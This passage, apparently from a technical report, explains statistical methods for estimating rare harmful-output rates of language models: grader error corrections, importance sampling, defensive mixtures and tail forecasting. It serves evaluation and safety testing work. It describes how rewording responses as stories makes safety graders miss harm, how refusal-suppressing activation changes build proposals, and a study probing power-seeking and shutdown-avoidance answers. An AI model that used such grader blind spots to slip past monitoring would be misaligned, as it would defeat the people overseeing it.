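Suppose the updated version in the running example fails once in 100,000 outputs, and the grader catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000. Among 300,000 outputs there are three failures on average, so the developer can expect 2.4 true flags and about 300 false ones. If the failure rate doubles, the expected number of flags rises from 302 to 305, but chance alone typically moves the count by about 17. Detecting the doubling from the number of flags would take about 195 million outputs from each version, or nearly 20 days' traffic, compared with 1.8 million with a perfect grader.

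A more accurate grader helps less than one might expect. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which is about predicting violent crime, shows that when 1% of cases are real, a flag is right at least half the time only if the sensitivity is at least 99 times the false positive rate. When 1 in 100,000 cases is real, the sensitivity has to be about 100,000 times the false positive rate. A grader with 80% sensitivity could then wrongly flag at most one in 125,000 harmless outputs.

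### Reviewing the flags

In the example, a person can read all 302 flagged outputs and discard the false ones. This removes F from the formula, provided the reviewer is right, and leaves a rate of confirmed failures of S × p. It does nothing for the failures that the grader missed. If the review confirms no failures among n outputs, the rule of three limits S × p to 3/n, so the upper bound on p is

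3 / (n × S)

With a sensitivity of 80%, the developer needs about 374,000 outputs instead of 299,572 to show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000.

The developer also has to measure S. If the grader catches all 20 of 20 known harmful outputs, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that S exceeds 86%, because a grader with a sensitivity of 86% would catch all 20 about 5% of the time. Dividing the sample size by 0.86 raises it to 348,000. But this calculation relies on two statements that can each be wrong 5% of the time, so the overall confidence is only 90%. Allowing each a 2.5% chance of error instead reduces the lower bound on S to 83% and raises the sample size to about 444,000. To show with 95% confidence that S exceeds 95%, the grader would have to catch 59 out of 59 harmful outputs.

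Known cases are hard to get for a rare behaviour. Cases that the same grader flagged can't be used to measure its sensitivity, because they exclude the ones it missed. Reading a random sample of unflagged outputs won't work either, because only about 1 in 500,000 of them is a missed failure. The developer therefore has to write harmful outputs or provoke the model into producing them, and the measured sensitivity applies to real failures only to the extent that they resemble these outputs.

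When people review the flagged outputs, it makes sense to set the grader to flag more freely. If it caught 95% of failures and wrongly flagged 1 in 100 harmless outputs, reviewers would have about 3,000 outputs to read from a sample of 300,000. Asking the same grader several times helps less, because a grader that misses a failure once will usually miss it again. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the design effect to repeated grading and finds that, on one benchmark, ten ratings of an item were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

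### Correcting the estimate instead

If nobody can review the flags, the developer can solve the formula for p. Writing r for the share of outputs flagged,

p = (r − F) / (S − F)

Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan–Gladen correction, from a 1978 paper on screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, add a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in S and F, which the developer estimates from human-labelled outputs. They simulated a grader that correctly classified 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, with 1,000 graded answers and 200 human labels in each run. They did 10,000 runs at each of 21 accuracy levels. At all but a few levels, the uncorrected 95% interval almost never contained the true accuracy. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time at every level.

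They also tried the method on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two responses. For six models, the corrected intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. None of the seven graders they examined there was accurate enough to beat simply having people label a random sample and ignoring the grader.

The method becomes impractical when the behaviour is rare. To estimate the running example's rate to within 1 in 100,000, the developer has to know F to within 0.8 in 100,000. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, this takes about 42 million human-labelled harmless outputs, even if the grader labels an unlimited number. Having people read all 300,000 outputs would take far less work, and having them read only the 302 flagged outputs would take even less.

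The test in *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same correction and has the same difficulty. It converts a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the flag rate, then lowers the flag-rate limit to allow for errors in the estimates of S and F. One of the paper's simulations used a limit of 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 graded outputs. In the running example, a version exactly at the limit would get 100.8 flags per 100,000 outputs, and one that never fails would get 100. F can't realistically be estimated precisely enough to distinguish these two versions.

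### Whether grader errors cancel

A common reply is that a comparison doesn't need an accurate grader, since the same mistakes affect both versions and cancel. With subscripts for the previous and updated versions, the difference between their flag rates is

S1p1 − S0p0 + F1(1 − p1) − F0(1 − p0)

If the update leaves S and F unchanged, this equals (S − F)(p1 − p0). The false flags cancel on average but still add noise, and the measured change is somewhat smaller than the true one. If the update changes how the model writes, S and F may change too. A rise in F from 1 to 1.1 per 1,000 would add 30 flags in 300,000 outputs, as many as a rise in the failure rate from 1 to 13.5 in 100,000. Reviewing the flags would show that the alarm was false. A fall in S is more dangerous because reviewing the flags can't reveal it. If S halves while the failure rate doubles, the number of confirmed failures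 stays the same.

A change in style alone can make graders miss more failures. In an experiment reported in *Know Thy Judge* (2025), a language model rewrote responses as stories. This had almost no effect on human judgements of harm, but the share of harmful responses missed by three safety graders rose by 12, 20 and 24 percentage points. If an update lowered a grader's sensitivity from 80% to 56%, a 24-point loss, it would hide a 43% rise in the true failure rate.

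In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the grader's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared estimate of the grader's error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The correction divides by S − F, which was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, where the grader was barely better than chance. With separate error rates for each model, the interval no longer excluded zero, but it ran from −64 to +53 points. Two versions of one model probably write more alike than Gemma and Qwen do, so this comparison is likely harder than most comparisons between versions.

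The problem can occur even when a grader's overall accuracy is good. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) asked six models about things that don't exist and used an automatic grader to count unsupported claims. The grader scored 0.916 on F1, a combined measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. By its labels, a follow-up message expressing confidence in the model's knowledge produced 9.3 points more unsupported claims than a neutral one. According to reference labels from a second language model, the difference was only 2.3 points, which is within sampling error. No human checked the reference labels. Crayton compared prompts rather than model versions, but the same equation applies.

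Fiedler and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) recommend measuring the grader's errors separately for each model. For a rare behaviour, this means reviewing the outputs the grader flags from both versions and testing its sensitivity on harmful outputs written in each version's style. Even if the grader catches 20 out of 20 of these harmful outputs for each version, its sensitivity could have fallen from 100% to 86%, which would hide a 16% rise in the failure rate.

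## Importance sampling for rare behaviour

Importance sampling can greatly reduce the number of outputs needed to estimate the rate of a rare behaviour. The developer samples from a second distribution, called the proposal, which shows the behaviour much more often, and then corrects for the difference. Under good conditions, a few hundred outputs can give an estimate as precise as several hundred thousand sampled directly. When conditions are bad, the method usually underestimates the rate, often with no sign of the error in the data.

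### The estimator

For a single prompt, let P(y) be the probability that the target model, whose rate the developer wants to know, produces the output y, and let Q(y) be the probability that the proposal produces it. Each is the product of the output's next-token probabilities, so anyone who can run both models can compute it. The ratio P(y)/Q(y) is the output's importance weight.

The developer draws n outputs from the proposal, grades them, and computes

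estimate = (sum of the weights of the outputs that show the behaviour) / n

On average, this estimate equals the behaviour rate p. The proposal produces a harmful output y with probability Q(y), and that output contributes P(y)/Q(y), so its average contribution is P(y). Summing P(y) over all harmful outputs gives p. This only requires the proposal to give nonzero probability to every harmful output the target model can produce.

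If 200 of 1,000 outputs sampled from the proposal distribution are harmful and their weights average 0.00005, the estimated rate of harmful outputs is 200 × 0.00005 / 1,000, or 1 in 100,000. An ordinary harmless output may have a weight near 1, so wrongly flagging one as harmful could add as much to the estimate as 20,000 harmful outputs. A person should therefore review the flags.

Some software divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, showed that this can make the estimate of a small probability much less accurate. In one experiment, which estimated a probability of 1% from 40 draws, dividing by n made the mean squared error 36 times smaller than with direct sampling, while dividing by the sum of the weights made it 67% larger.

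### How precise the estimate is

Let r be the behaviour's rate under the proposal, and let c be the coefficient of variation of the weights among the harmful outputs, meaning their standard deviation divided by their mean. The mean weight of a harmful output must be p/r, because r times that mean equals p. The mean of the squared weights is then (p/r)² × (1 + c²). Each draw contributes a weight with probability r and zero otherwise, so the variance of one draw is

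r × (p/r)² × (1 + c²) − p²

Dividing by p² gives the relative variance per sample:

(1 + c²)/r − 1

With r = 0.2 and c = 1, the relative variance is 9, so 500 samples give a relative error of √(9/500), or 13%. In direct sampling, the proposal is the target model itself, so r = p, c = 0, and the relative variance is 1/p − 1. For a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 outputs, direct sampling needs about 556,000 outputs for the same precision.

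The rate p does not appear in the formula, so the number of samples needed depends only on the quality of the proposal. The table gives this number for a relative error of 10%. To reach the same error, direct sampling would need 10 million samples for a behaviour at the running example's limit of 1 in 100,000.

| Variation of the weights, c | Proposal shows the behaviour in 2% of outputs | In 20% | In 90% |
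|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,900 | 400 | 11 |
| 1 | 9,900 | 900 | 122 |
| 10 | 505,000 | 50,400 | 11,100 |
| 100 | 50 million | 5 million | 1.1 million |

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the same variance into a part due to the scarcity of cases, (1 − r)/r, and a part due to uneven weights, c²/r. A perfect proposal would produce only harmful outputs, in the same proportions as the target model does. Every weight would then equal p, so a single sample would give p exactly, but constructing this proposal requires knowing p.

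Uneven weights are the harder part to control, because an output's weight is the product of the ratios at all its tokens. If the proposal makes each token of a 200-token reply just under 5% less likely than the target model does, each ratio is 1.05 and the reply's weight is 1.05^200, or about 17,000. Pushing a proposal harder towards the behaviour raises r, but usually raises c too.

### A proposal made from the target model

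Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied the method to harmful replies. They first sampled directly, sending 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks to five safety-trained open models and drawing 10,000 outputs per request at temperature 1. A grader model scored each output.

| Model | Requests with a harmful reply at temperature 0, one output each | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 outputs |
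|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3, 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

In small samples, the larger Llama model gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen did, but it gave harmful answers to more requests than Qwen once each request had over 1,000 outputs. A comparison of two models can therefore reverse when the samples are large enough to include rarer failures.

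Angell and colleagues created the proposal by altering the target model's internal activations as it generated text, so that it refused less often. They could adjust the strength of this change, blend the altered model's next-token probabilities with the original's, and return to the original model after a set number of tokens. The last two options keep the proposal close to the target and the weights more even.

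Angell and colleagues chose the settings with the cross-entropy method. It generates outputs under randomly chosen settings, grades them and computes importance weights for the harmful ones. It then selects the setting that gives these outputs the highest weighted average log-probability, which is the setting closest to the perfect proposal by a standard measure of distance. Scoring a new setting takes one pass over the existing outputs, without generating more text. Angell and colleagues ran the method on 10% of the requests and used the chosen setting for all of them. This setting gave a lower error on every model than the other strengths they tried.

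Estimates from 500 to 1,000 samples per request generally matched those from 10,000 direct samples, which is 10 to 20 times as many. The method also worked for sycophancy and invented facts, tested on two models with 20 leading questions for each behaviour. It helped most where the behaviour was rarest.

The match is weaker evidence for the rarest behaviours. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a reference sample of 10,000 contains one case on average, so its estimate has a relative error of 100%. Such a sample contains no cases 37% of the time, and Angell and colleagues left out requests whose reference estimate was zero. To be as precise as this reference, an estimate from 500 samples needs a relative variance of only about 500, which a proposal with r = 0.2 would achieve even if c were 10. Some of the paper's estimates are far lower, down to 5 in a trillion, and direct sampling could not check those.

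They then asked another model to reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective at eliciting harm. The probability of a harmful reply often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability was about 1 in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst rewording. Direct sampling from the larger Llama model on a subset of 100 requests supported the general result. At least one of 100 outputs was harmful for 11% of the original wordings and 61% of the worst rewordings.

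A precise estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence of the rate across users. Angell and colleagues used estimates from many wordings to forecast the worst case among unseen ones.

The method also needs access to the model's weights, so an outside tester who can only send requests cannot use it in this form. The experiments covered only single replies from fairly small models that do not write out reasoning before they answer. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend the estimator to reasoning and to conversations by multiplying the ratios over all the text the model writes. This is correct, but the ratios can diverge far more when an agent writes thousands of tokens.

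### Sampling over prompts as well

To estimate a rate over many prompts, the developer can draw a new prompt for each proposal output and apply the same formula. In the running example's medication case, all the previous version's failures fall in 1% of turns. If the proposal fails on 20% of medication questions, and its failures always occur in the same proportions as the target model's, then r is 0.2% over all prompts, and achieving a relative error of 10% takes about 50,000 samples.

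The developer can reduce the number of samples further by also choosing prompts unevenly. If half the sampled prompts are about medication instead of 1%, each medication prompt gets an extra weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. The rate r rises to 10%, and about 900 samples are enough. The developer needs to know only each topic's share of traffic, not the probability of each prompt.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a setting in which all the randomness comes from the prompt. They tested three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, on random prompts from eight distributions, such as hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code, and English or Spanish words. Each token in a prompt was drawn independently. The behaviour they measured was whether the model's most probable next token was a chosen target token. For each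 model and distribution, they chose 256 targets for which the probability of this was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

Each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 model calls, too few for direct sampling to find most of these events even once. Wu and Hilton estimated the true probabilities from about 4.3 billion direct samples. The rarest events appeared only about four times in those samples, so their reference probabilities were uncertain by about half.

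They compared two importance-sampling methods with two methods that never need to find a case:

- One importance-sampling method chose each prompt token separately, favouring tokens that raised the target token's score. It did best on the smaller models.
- The other changed whole prompts step by step in a random walk, so it could find combinations of tokens that worked together. It did best on the larger models.
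- A third method split the model's internal activations into two parts and recombined parts from different prompts, treating them as independent. It did worse than both importance-sampling methods.
- The last fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. It was barely better than guessing the same constant for every token.

The ranking varied between prompt distributions. Single-token outputs are also far simpler than harmful replies, and these methods compute their weights from known token probabilities, which real prompts lack.

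Importance sampling cannot work when the search finds no examples of the rare behaviour. Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* illustrates this with a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its prompt. Finding a prompt that produces a particular hash is infeasible, but treating the hash as random gives a good estimate of the probability of that output.

Estimates of zero also complicate the ranking. Wu and Hilton's error measure is infinite at zero, so they adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to the known true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a developer would not have these probabilities. They propose a measure that stays finite at zero and can penalise underestimates more than overestimates. The choice of penalty changed which method did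 best in their experiments. The recombination method tends to overestimate, so it did best when underestimates were penalised much more heavily, while their own method often did best when the two errors were penalised about equally. The heavier penalty on underestimates is more suitable for a release decision.

### When the proposal misses one form of the behaviour

A behaviour usually takes several forms, and a proposal may produce only some of them. Suppose the target model fails at the limit of 1 in 100,000. One-fifth of the failures are openly dangerous instructions, and the rest are polite answers with a wrong dose. The proposal gives openly dangerous instructions 20% of the time but a wrong dose only once in a million outputs.

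In 1,000 samples, the developer will almost certainly see about 200 dangerous instructions and no wrong doses. Each dangerous instruction has a weight of about 0.00001, so the estimate is 0.2 in 100,000. This is a fifth of the true rate, even though the apparent relative error of 6% makes the estimate look precise.

The estimator is still correct on average, because about one run in 1,000 includes a wrong dose, whose weight of 8 raises that run's estimate to 0.8%, or 800 times the true rate. Over all possible runs, the relative variance is about 640,000 per sample, more than six times that of direct sampling, but a typical run shows no sign of this. Owen (2018) writes in *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can turn a problem "from intractable to easy" when done well, but can also give infinite variance.

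The usual diagnostics do not detect the problem. One is the effective number of cases, which is the number of harmful outputs divided by 1 + c². Here the observed weights are all equal, so it comes to the full 200. Another checks whether the weights of all outputs, including harmless ones, average 1. The missing wrong doses lower that average by less than 0.00001, too small a change to detect in any realistic sample. Yang and colleagues point out that, in general, the observed weights cannot show whether the sample is missing some forms of the behaviour.

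Real cases from outside the proposal give a better check. If the developer has five harmful replies from direct sampling or user traffic, they can compute the proposal's probability of each. In this example, there is a 99.97% chance that at least one of the five is a wrong dose, and its weight of 8 would be far larger than the weights of 0.00001. Finding five real cases takes 500,000 direct outputs on average, so this check is mainly useful for a version already in use.

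A high estimate is more trustworthy than a low one. The estimate is never negative and its average is the true rate p, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 20 times p in at most 5% of runs, however poor the proposal. Dividing the estimate by 20 therefore gives a valid 95% lower bound on p. For example, if the developer's limit is 1 in 100,000 and a few hundred samples give an estimate of 30 in 100,000, the lower bound is 1.5 in 100,000 and the developer can reject the version. No similar rule turns a low estimate into an upper bound.

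### How well current proposals cover a behaviour

Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) measured this coverage directly in *PosteriorBench*. They drew 50 million short responses from a small Qwen model for each of 20 prompts and labelled them by text patterns, such as a swear word, a Chinese character or the word "goblin". They chose 21 combinations of prompt and behaviour, with rates from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. The sample contained hundreds of real cases of even the rarest of these behaviours, so they could check whether a proposal gave those cases a reasonable probability.

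A proposal had to show the behaviour in at least 10% of its outputs. The proposals that took less compute used a specially written instruction or altered activations, as Angell and colleagues do. Those that took more came from further training. No method combined low compute with a faithful match to the way the model shows the behaviour. The low-compute proposals stopped improving after about 100,000 model calls. Proposals trained on real cases kept improving but matched the low-compute ones only after about a million calls, most of them spent finding the cases.

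The samples show poor coverage of the original model's swearing. When asked what "get sandbagged" means, the original model rarely swears, and when it does, the swearing appears in the middle of an ordinary explanation. A proposal that used an instruction chosen by the best selection rule swore in 28% of its outputs, but those outputs were hostile rants. The proposal with altered activations produced near-gibberish containing swear words.

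Xun and colleagues used each proposal to estimate the behaviour's rate from 960 outputs. Estimates from the best low-compute methods were wrong by an average factor of 20 to 90. The most accurate proposal, trained on real cases with a budget of nearly 4 million calls, was wrong by a factor of about four, or a little over three after blending with the original model. Direct sampling with the same budget would find nearly 40 cases of a 1 in 100,000 behaviour and estimate its rate to within about 16%. Training a proposal was therefore a poor use of the budget for estimating a single rate.

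The estimates were usually too low. A proposal needs roughly e^D / r outputs, where D is the average, over the target model's real cases, of the logarithm of how under-represented each case is among the proposal's cases. Of 4,968 proposals that met the 10% requirement, 1,394 needed fewer than 960 outputs by this formula, and their median estimate was only about 7% too low. Most of the others underestimated the rate, and the error was larger for proposals that needed more outputs. For the swearing example, the instruction-based proposal had a D of 25, so it would need hundreds of billions of outputs, while direct sampling finds one case per 18,000 outputs.

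These results are compatible with those of Angell and colleagues. Altering activations worked for some of the behaviours that Xun and colleagues tested, but for others, such as mentioning goblins, it failed on every attempt, however common or rare the behaviour was. Suppressing refusals may give more natural replies than forcing an unusual word into an answer. But the low-compute methods also covered real cases poorly on models with 27 and 31 billion parameters. All methods did worse on two harmful behaviours in full-length replies from the small model, partly because differences in probability accumulate over more tokens.

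Yang and colleagues report much larger efficiency gains from a proposal distribution they built by changing the target model's weights. They guided the changes with a signal that correlates with the event, so they did not need to find an example of the event first. They tested the method on two models, the larger with 2.6 billion parameters, and on more than 300 events with known probabilities. For events defined by the presence of a chosen token, with probabilities below 1 in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, with training included. On the smaller model, estimates from 128 samples were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability 95% of the time. That would help distinguish a risk of 1 in a million from 1 in a billion, but not detect a doubling. The signal has to cover every important form of the event, because the rest of the method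 cannot recover a form that the signal does not cover.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, without a separate proposal distribution. They repeatedly move the sampling budget towards partly written outputs that seem more likely to end in the rare event. They found this more efficient and reliable than direct sampling on safety-related tasks. It would presumably help least with failures that look harmless until their last few words.

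### What protection costs

Hesterberg's remedy for missed forms is a defensive mixture, in which a fixed share λ of the samples comes from the target model itself. The combined proposal gives each output the probability

λ × P(y) + (1 − λ) × Q(y)

The mixture probability of y is at least λ × P(y), so no weight can exceed 1/λ. If half the samples come from the target model, no weight exceeds 2. For a rare behaviour, the variance is then at most about twice that of direct sampling, whatever distribution the other half comes from. Hesterberg generally drew between 10% and 50% of samples from the target, with larger shares for harder problems.

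In the wrong-dose example, an even mixture reduces the relative variance from 640,000 to about 142,000. That is still 1.4 times the variance of direct sampling, so the mixture would need 1.4 times as many samples for the same precision. If the original proposal had covered both forms well, with r = 0.2 and c = 1, mixing would have raised the relative variance from 9 to 19, and the developer would have needed about twice as many samples.

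Sampling from a mixture can make a rare behaviour harder to rule out. Suppose the target model produces a form of the behaviour at rate p and the other proposal never produces it. Each draw from an even mixture then contains it with probability p/2. By the rule of three, the developer needs about 6/p draws without the behaviour to rule out a rate of p with 95% confidence, twice as many as with direct sampling. For the limit of 1 in 100,000, that is about 599,000 samples instead of 299,572. If only a tenth of the samples come from the target model, the developer needs about 30/p.

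Only outputs sampled directly from the target model count towards ruling out an unknown form of the behaviour. Importance sampling reduces the number of samples needed to estimate the rate of the forms its proposal can reach, but not the number needed for a worst-case bound. A developer can report the two results separately, for example an estimate of 0.2 in 100,000 for the forms found, and an upper bound of 3/n for all other forms, from n direct outputs that show no instance of the behaviour.

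This guarantee holds only if the developer chooses between the two models once for each whole output. Angell and colleagues instead mix the models at every token. If the target model has a share α in each next-token probability, one token's ratio is at most 1/α, but the ratio for T tokens can be as large as (1/α)^T. With equal shares and a reply of 100 tokens, the limit is 2^100, or about 10^30, which is too large to be useful in practice. Switching back to the target model after 16 tokens lowers the limit to 65,536. Token-by-token blending cannot replace the defensive mixture, but it can still improve a proposal. It brought every method that Xun and colleagues tried it on closer to the real cases.

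### Comparing two versions

Each version has its own output probabilities, so each needs its own weights. The developer can still use one set of sampled outputs for both, since Hesterberg notes that a single simulation can serve several target distributions. With P0 and P1 for the previous and updated versions, the estimated net change is the average of

(P1(y) − P0(y)) / Q(y)

over all the samples, with harmless outputs counting as zero. This can be far more precise than running both versions on the same prompts, because it compares their probabilities for exactly the same reply. If the update left those probabilities unchanged, the estimated change is exactly zero. If it doubled the probability of every harmful reply, and the proposal had r = 0.2 and c = 1 for the previous version, 500 samples would measure the increase to within about 13%. Direct sampling took 1.8 million turns from each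 version for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling at all.

The developer can also use recorded failures as the sample. With 100 failures from the previous version's traffic, the average of P1(y)/P0(y) over them estimates how much more or less often the updated version gives those kinds of reply. This method requires no new outputs, but the ratios can vary widely if the two versions word long replies differently.

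Both calculations can be badly wrong when the proposal is built from the previous version's known failures. Suppose the update fixes all 80 daily failures on medication and introduces 80 on legal questions. With a proposal designed to bring out medication failures, the estimate would be a fall from 80 to 0, when the true net change is zero. The estimate would look precise because the proposal covers the previous version's failures well, but the sample would contain none of the new legal failures.

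A safer design draws from three sources: a proposal built from the previous version, another built in the same way from the updated version, and the updated version itself. The developer computes every weight against the combined probability of all three. The second proposal may find new forms of the behaviour that the first misses, but only direct outputs from the updated version can put an upper bound on the rate of forms that both proposals miss.

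## Extrapolating from common failures to rare ones

Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 takes 299,572 clean outputs. A developer who cannot generate that many can try to infer the rate from more common events. Researchers have tried four ways of doing this with language models: using a small set of prompts to forecast how risky the worst prompt in a large set will be, splitting a rare event into a sequence of more likely ones, changing the sampling to make the event more likely, and measuring a copy of the model that fails often. All four assume that rare failures follow the same pattern as common ones.

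### Forecasting the riskiest prompt

A prompt that has produced only harmless outputs may still have a 1 in 1,000 or a 1 in a billion chance of producing a harmful one. Anthropic's forecasting method uses these probabilities, called q(x) in earlier sections, to predict how dangerous the worst prompt will be in a much larger set than the developer has tested.

1. The developer estimates q for each test prompt.
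2. They convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log q), which is higher for riskier prompts.
3. They fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of test prompts that score at least ψ.
4. The worst of n prompts should score close to the level that a share 1/n of prompts reach. Setting S to 1/n gives ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a, and q = exp(−exp(−ψ)) turns this score back into a probability.

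The line implies that whenever n grows tenfold, the logarithm of the worst probability shrinks by the same factor. Suppose that 1 in 100 test prompts has a q of at least 10^−6, and 1 in 1,000 has a q of at least 10^−4. The magnitude of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Two more tenfold increases in n reduce it to 2.67 and then 1.78, so the worst of 100,000 prompts should have a q of about 1.7%. The forecast is sensitive to the few prompts it is based on. If the q for 1 in 1,000 had been 10^−4.5 instead of 10^−4, the forecast would have been 0.3%.

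The straight line comes from extreme value theory. For a wide range of distributions, the largest of many independent draws approximately follows one of three families of distributions. The upper tail of one of these, the Gumbel, is straight on this plot. The researchers chose the Gumbel by analogy with the steady way a model's error falls during training, and they list testing the other families as future work.

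For their main test, the researchers had a model without the usual refusals write 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They computed the probability that each of four Claude models would reply with a specific revealing sentence. This calculation takes one pass through the model and no sampling. For misaligned actions, they generated 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions for an assistant) and asked two-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to make forecasts for sets up to 1,000 times larger. They compared their method, which fits a line to the ten highest scores, with a log-normal model, which fits a bell curve to all the scores.

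| Forecast | Average error, Gumbel tail | Average error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous substances: q of the worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous substances: share of prompts with q above a threshold | 0.80 | 3.7 |
| Dangerous substances: chance of at least one failure in n outputs | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions: q of the worst system prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions: share of system prompts with q above 50% | 1.05 | 4.1 |

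The errors are in powers of ten, so an average error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of 50. About 72% of the worst-prompt forecasts for dangerous substances were within a factor of ten, and Anthropic gives 86% for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. A minority of very large misses must therefore account for much of the average. The Gumbel method underestimated the worst prompt 34% of the time, and the log-normal method did so 72% of the time.

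Most of these tests avoided the most demanding step, which is measuring q when many different outputs count as harmful. The researchers tried this on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 100 to 500 outputs per prompt, and the average error was only 0.17. But the riskiest prompts in that test failed often enough for the failures to appear in so few outputs. If the riskiest of 1,000 prompts fail once in 1,000 outputs, seeing ten failures on each takes about 10,000 outputs per prompt. Because the developer doesn't know in advance which prompts are riskiest, sampling all 1,000 this many times would take about 10 million outputs, although the researchers suggest dropping unpromising prompts early.

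The method gives no confidence interval. Even if the line is exactly right, the worst of n prompts will exceed the forecast 63% of the time, because that is the chance that at least one of n prompts falls in the top 1/n. A developer can lower this chance to 5% by using 20n in place of n, which raises the forecast in the example above from 1.7% to 9%. This adjustment accounts for chance variation in which prompts arrive, but not for errors in the line.

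These errors are too large for comparing two similar versions. The researchers also used forecasts to choose which of two models would find the more dangerous prompt for a fixed budget. The forecasts were correct in 63% of cases, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. They were correct in 79% of cases when the two probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100. A doubling in probability between versions would be far too small for this method to detect.

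### Splitting a rare event into likelier ones

Some failures have degrees. A reply that runs to 20,000 tokens has passed 1,000 and 5,000 on the way, and each step is much more likely than the whole. If F1 to F4 are increasingly severe events, each contained in the one before, then

P(F4) = P(F1) × P(F2 | F1) × P(F3 | F2) × P(F4 | F3)

Level splitting, or subset simulation, estimates each factor separately. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models under the name RareTrap, with a probability of 0.1 for each level.

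Suppose a developer wants the probability that a random prompt produces a reply of at least 20,000 tokens.

1. They run 1,000 random prompts. The longest 100 replies have at least 900 tokens, so 900 becomes the first threshold.
2. They make nine small random changes in a row to each of those 100 prompts. A change stands only if the new reply still reaches 900 tokens, and a further rule keeps likely prompts likely and unlikely ones unlikely. This gives a new set of 1,000 prompts, of which 900 needed new outputs. The longest 100 replies now reach 1,700 tokens.
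3. They repeat the process from those 100 prompts, and the longest 100 replies reach 8,000 tokens.
4. They repeat it once more, and 100 of the 1,000 replies reach 20,000 tokens.

The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 100/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. It took 3,700 outputs, and direct sampling with that many would most likely have found no cases. If the prompts at each level were independent, the relative error would be about 19%, and direct sampling would need about 278,000 outputs to match it. The true error is larger because prompts descended from the same ancestor resemble each other.

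A real run on Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed almost this path. The thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and the final share was 33.5%, which gives a rate of 3.35 in 10,000. Eshra and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 and ten open-weight models. On the open models, they measured extreme repetition as well as length. Many of these failures weren't rare, and in 16 of the 40 open-model tests, at least a tenth of the first 200 prompts triggered the failure and the method stopped there.

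Those rates apply to an artificial prompt distribution. The method must be able to change prompts in small steps, so it draws a list of random numbers and uses a second model's vocabulary to turn them into 40 tokens of text. Replacing that second model changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the results as a common basis for comparing models, not as rates that users would experience.

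Five runs of the method were compared with direct sampling for each of four combinations of model and behaviour. The average of the five runs fell inside the 95% interval from direct sampling every time, as did most single runs. The comparisons did not cover much rarer events, and the paper makes no claim about accuracy for them. Repeated runs show how much the estimate varies, but they give no upper confidence bound, because every run may miss the same kind of prompt.

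The threshold can also stay the same from one level to the next, which can happen when many replies have exactly the same length. Every prompt in the set then already meets the next threshold, so the true factor is 1, but the formula still multiplies by 0.1, which makes the estimate ten times too low. In one test on Qwen3-14B, the threshold stayed at 275 tokens for two levels in a row, and Eshra and colleagues gave no estimate for that run. If a grader only marked replies as harmful or harmless, this problem would arise from the start, so the developer would need a score for how close a harmless reply came to being harmful.

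### Tilting a chain of outputs towards the event

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) keep the prompt fixed and change the output step by step. Their method is a form of importance sampling that needs no separate proposal model. It uses a numerical score φ for the property of interest and a bias b that sets how strongly to favour high scores.

1. Start with an ordinary output from the model.
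2. Cut it at a random point and let the model write a new ending.
3. If the new output scores higher, keep it. If it scores lower, keep it with probability e^(b × (new score − old score)), and otherwise return to the old output.
4. Repeat many thousands of times, then raise b and continue.

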